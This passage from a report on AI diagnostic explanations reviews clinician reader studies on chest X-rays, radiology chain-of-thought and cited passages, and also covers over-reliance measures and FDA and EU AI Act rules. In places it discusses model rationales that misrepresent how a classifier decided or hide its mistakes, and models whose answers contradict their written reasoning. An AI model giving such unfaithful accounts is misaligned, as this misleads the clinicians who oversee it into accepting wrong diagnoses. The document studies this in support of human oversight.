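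The flawed chains in CRMed could help test whether the diagnosis depends on the reasoning. Researchers could insert a false step, as in CoT-Mediate, and reward the model when its answer follows the change. But a model trained this way would also be more likely to follow its own mistakes. In the ICML study, the models that best resisted false reasoning also most often gave answers that contradicted what they had written.

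## Showing rationales to clinicians

A rationale is useful if it helps clinicians accept an AI system's correct diagnoses and reject its wrong ones. Clinicians can prefer explanations that don't improve these decisions.

### Measuring whether a rationale helps

Overall accuracy is not enough to judge an explanation, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Accuracy can rise because people get better at spotting errors, or just because they agree more often with a system that is usually right. Take 100 invented cases in which the advice is right 70 times:

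| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 74 |
| Explanation A | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 78 |
| Explanation B | 56 of 70 | 22 of 30 | 78 |

Readers are equally accurate with either explanation, but A only makes them more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose another hospital uses the system on different patients, and its advice is right only half the time. If readers accept correct advice and reject wrong advice at the same rates as before, they make 70 correct decisions in 100 with A, the same as with no explanation, and 77 with B.

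A stricter test asks for the clinician's own diagnosis before showing the advice. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

$$R_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\text{switched to the right advice}}{\text{started wrong, advice right}}, \qquad R_{\text{self}} = \frac{\text{kept the right answer}}{\text{started right, advice wrong}}$$

Ideally both would be 1. A low $R_{\text{self}}$ is a sign of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong.

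Clinicians can rely too much on AI advice even when no persuasive text comes with it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because advice alone can mislead, the effect of a rationale has to be measured against the same advice without one.

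### Four kinds of explanation for chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?*, the 2024 study by Kayser and colleagues, made this comparison with 85 participants, all doctors or medical students. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Most came from the UK and Romania, and each had passed a screening test with three X-rays.

Each participant read 80 films, 20 in each of four conditions:

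- the AI's advice with no explanation
- the advice with a saliency map
- the advice with a rationale
- the advice with both.

The advice was always a single finding, such as "pneumonia". Participants received background on the patient and rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the films so that the advice was right 70% of the time. They told participants that each condition used a different AI model, but the same classifier produced all the advice. They randomised the order of the conditions and promised double pay to the best 20% of participants.

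The rationales came from a system trained on MIMIC-NLE that first makes a diagnosis and then explains it. Three radiologists rated the explanations. When the suggested diagnosis was wrong, they judged the explanation by how correctly it pointed out findings that would be relevant to that diagnosis. An explanation for a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia could therefore score well by describing an opacity that was really there.

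Splitting the explanations at the median rating gives four combinations:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| **Less correct explanation** | Revealing: the poor explanation can expose the error | Confusing: the poor explanation can cast doubt on good advice |
| **More correct explanation** | Misleading: true details can make a wrong diagnosis convincing | Convincing: true details support a right diagnosis |

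Kayser and colleagues call the revealing and convincing explanations "insightful" because they are correct when the advice is correct and wrong when the advice is wrong. They call the other two kinds "deceptive".

#### What the readers got right and wrong

Over all the films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared once the researchers separated right advice from wrong advice:

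| Films | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Rationale alone, compared with both | −7.3 |
| Advice wrong | Rationale alone, compared with saliency map | −6.2 |
| Advice right, explanation less correct | Rationale alone, compared with both | +5.7 |
| Advice right, explanation less correct | Rationale alone, compared with saliency map | +6.6 |
| Correctness of explanation and advice matched | Both, compared with no explanation | +6.3 |
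| Correctness of explanation and advice matched | Both, compared with rationale alone | +7.1 |
| Correctness of explanation and advice matched | Both, compared with saliency map | +4.5 |

(These are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences in the readers' skill and the films' difficulty.)

Rationales made participants agree with the AI more often, which explains the results in the first four rows. They agreed 67.3% of the time when the AI's advice came with a rationale alone, and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. The most dangerous combination was wrong advice with a fairly correct rationale, which made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree than with no explanation.

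Some of these effects were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but showing both kinds of explanation still helped when the explanations were insightful.

That benefit is also hard to obtain in practice. A hospital can't limit explanations to cases where the explanation and the advice are both right or both wrong, because nobody knows in advance which cases those are. On the films where one was right and the other wrong, showing both seemed to reduce accuracy by 3.9 points, though this result narrowly missed significance. The more practical lesson for developers is that a rationale helps most if it is visibly worse when the diagnosis is wrong. Training a generator to write like a radiologist whether or not the classifier is right could make wrong diagnoses harder to spot.

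#### The cost in errors

Suppose a hospital uses the system for 100 X-rays and the advice is wrong for 30 of them. Accuracy on those 30 would be 7.3 percentage points lower with rationales alone than with both kinds of explanation, which means about $30 \times 0.073 = 2.2$ more errors.

However, readers with rationales alone did better when right advice came with a weak explanation. If 25 of the 70 films with right advice had a weak explanation, the gain of 5.7 points would prevent $25 \times 0.057 = 1.4$ errors. This gain partly offsets the loss, which helps explain why the overall difference was not significant. If the classifier were right only half the time, the same rates would give 3.7 extra errors and prevent only 1.0.

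The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Wrong advice in this study always named a finding the patient did not have, so accepting it meant a false alarm, which could lead to treatment for a pneumonia that wasn't there. Rejecting correct advice meant missing a real finding. Which error is worse depends on the disease and the treatment. The system never wrongly called a case normal, so the study can't show whether a rationale would also persuade readers to accept that mistake.

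Readers' improvement when the advice was correct is also weak evidence for rationales. Radiologists had rated those explanations as relatively poor, so the explanations probably helped by making readers more likely to agree with the advice, rather than by giving them better evidence.

#### What the readers preferred

At the end, participants ranked the four conditions from 1 (best) to 4. Rationales alone had the best average rank, 1.85, followed by rationales with saliency maps at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and saliency maps alone at 3.11. Participants also thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with rationales, though the two were equally accurate by design.

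Readers also spent longer on each film when they were shown a rationale. They averaged 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a saliency map, 42.8 with a rationale and 43.1 with both.

Survey respondents rated rationales best on all five qualities, including the transparency of "how the AI came to a diagnosis". But they could not tell whether the rationales described that process accurately. People may find a text transparent just because it is clear and sounds like a colleague, as the doctors' ratings of the hip-fracture system also suggested.

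#### Correctness is not faithfulness

Kayser and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were, but did not vary or test how faithful they were, meaning how well the rationales and saliency maps reflected the information the classifier had used. The results therefore don't show whether a more faithful rationale would help clinicians.

When participants rightly disagreed with the AI, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. For example, a map that highlights a shoulder gives the reader a reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia. The researchers found no such pattern for rationales. One possible explanation is that the maps reflected some of the classifier's mistakes, while the rationales hid them.

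A direct test of whether faithful rationales help clinicians would need more than one film per reader. If two classifiers both cite the pleural line as evidence of pneumothorax, but one actually relies on the chest drain, someone reading a single film will respond to both in the same way. The unfaithful rationale does harm only later, on films without a drain. Researchers could give readers a series of films with either faithful or unfaithful rationales, then check how well the readers predict which new films the classifier will get wrong.

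### Later reader studies

The later studies measure different things, and several do not test the same advice without a written reason. The one most comparable to the 2024 study is also the most favourable to rationales.

#### Chain-of-thought for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a chain-of-thought of about 190 words.

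Radiologists with the chain-of-thought were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer (uncertainty range 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. However, the rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this:

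| | Short answer | Ranked list | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists matched it when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists matched it when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations.)

The chain-of-thought was much safer than the ranked list, which seems to have drawn radiologists towards the model's wrong diagnoses. Radiologists agreed with the model's right diagnoses more often with the chain-of-thought than with the short answer, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong ones. This result is closer to explanation A in the invented example than to explanation B.

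The chain-of-thought group also received better advice, because the model got one more of the 20 cases right than it did with the short answer. If correct advice raised the radiologists' accuracy on that case by 50 points, it would account for 2.5 of the 7.2 points. One analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice and explanations still favoured the chain-of-thought. Another, limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, found 94.0% accuracy with the chain-of-thought and 89.6% with the short answer, but the difference was not significant.

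Spitzer and colleagues' results therefore differ from those of the 2024 study on whether text improves overall accuracy, but not on whether it helps readers reject wrong advice. Part of the difference may be because GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so agreeing with it more often was a good strategy. The texts in Spitzer and colleagues' study were also much longer and gave several steps to check, which could make them more useful than the single sentences in the 2024 study.

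*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found no link between the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning and the accuracy of its diagnosis, and concluded that showing physicians the reasoning was unlikely to improve their performance. The researchers did not test this prediction, partly because the reasoning was too long for physicians to read before an appointment.

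#### Citations that appear to support the answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 written questions, first alone. They then received an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical sources, along with passages cited to support it. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own answers.

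Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Because they had answered twice, Chanda and colleagues could calculate the two rates defined earlier:

| | Switched to CORA's right answer ($R_{\text{AI}}$) | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong ($R_{\text{self}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
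| Judged at least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Judged no citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This result closely resembles the "misleading" combination in the chest X-ray study, where fairly correct rationales made wrong advice more convincing.

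Physicians still had good reason to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions for which most raters found a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But a supportive citation can be dangerous when the answer is wrong.

These figures don't prove that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. A physician who already doubted CORA's answer may have been less willing to call a citation supportive, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The study also didn't test CORA's answer without citations. Citations also differ from rationales because a physician can read the cited source, but can only check a generated sentence about an X-ray against the film.

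#### Confidence, trust and speed

Many studies measure clinicians' opinions of the explanations or how quickly they work with them. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions using explanations in four formats: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. The format affected how long they took, how hard the task felt and how much they trusted the system, but not their accuracy. Trust was highest with highlighted text. However, accuracy averaged 97.5% with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, which left little room for any format to improve it.

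Myronenko and colleagues report that seeing a model's full reasoning made radiologists more confident in reading chest X-rays and reduced the time to finish a report. In a similar study of CT scans, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the average reported time fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes per case. That would be a large practical benefit if the reports were equally good, but diagnostic accuracy and safety still need separate evaluation.

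The CT study also asked radiologists to rate the statement "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions." They can't answer this reliably, because someone who has accepted a wrong conclusion normally believes it is right. To measure this bias, researchers have to include cases with known AI errors and count how often radiologists accept them.

*iSight* (2026) had eight pathologists assess 200 images of stained tissue and measured how often they changed an answer that differed from the AI's. It tested the AI's suggestions, not written reasons. Whether a high rate of change is good depends on how often the AI was right.

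#### Two explanations that agree

The 2024 study is a good reason to test rationales together with saliency maps, but an experiment outside medicine suggests a risk. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from a system that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments based on each source. When the two assessments agreed, participants followed the advice more often, although the researchers had set it to be right 75% of the time in either case. Showing a disagreement did not change participants' decisions.

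A clinician might likewise treat a sentence about the right lower lobe and a heatmap over the same area as independent evidence. In the chest X-ray system, both come from the same classifier's features, so a single mistake could affect both. Clinicians know far more about X-rays than most people know about used cars, which may make them better at using disagreement.

### What regulators ask about the basis of a recommendation

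In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions is legally a medical device unless it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance issued in January 2026. The fourth criterion, the most relevant to rationales, is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation.

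Software that analyses a medical image, however, fails the first criterion, and the FDA's definition of a medical image includes X-rays and pathology images. A system that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray is therefore a device, no matter how good its rationales are.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), describes a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for this program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and a professional reviews and finalises the text. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it becomes a device that the FDA intends to oversee.

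For software that works only from text, a generated rationale would cover just part of what the FDA recommends under the fourth criterion. The FDA also wants a plain-language account of:

- the general method behind the recommendations
- the data that the developers used, so that professionals can judge whether it represents their patients
- the results of clinical validation
- relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs.

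The guidance adds that professionals benefit from understanding how the software's logic was applied to the patient. A rationale could provide this understanding, but only if it is faithful. The FDA's recommendations for this criterion don't include a test of faithfulness.

The FDA also accounts for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. In its view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alert for a pneumothorax would probably fail for this reason even if it didn't use an image. The guidance does not set out what a product must explain once it counts as a device.

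The European Union's AI Act instead sets general duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical technologies remain subject to these duties after this year's amendments, according to the industry body MedTech Europe (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The amendments came into force in July (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules could change again before then, because a separate proposal would make medical device law the main framework (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

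Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Neither article requires a written reason for each diagnosis or sets a standard for how faithful such a reason must be.

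A rationale could help a developer meet Article 13, but fluent text alone would be weak evidence that clinicians can interpret the output correctly. A reader study that includes known errors would be much better. If rationales alone made clinicians in that study more likely to accept wrong diagnoses, as they did in the 2024 study, the developer would have to explain how the product still supports the oversight that Article 14 requires.
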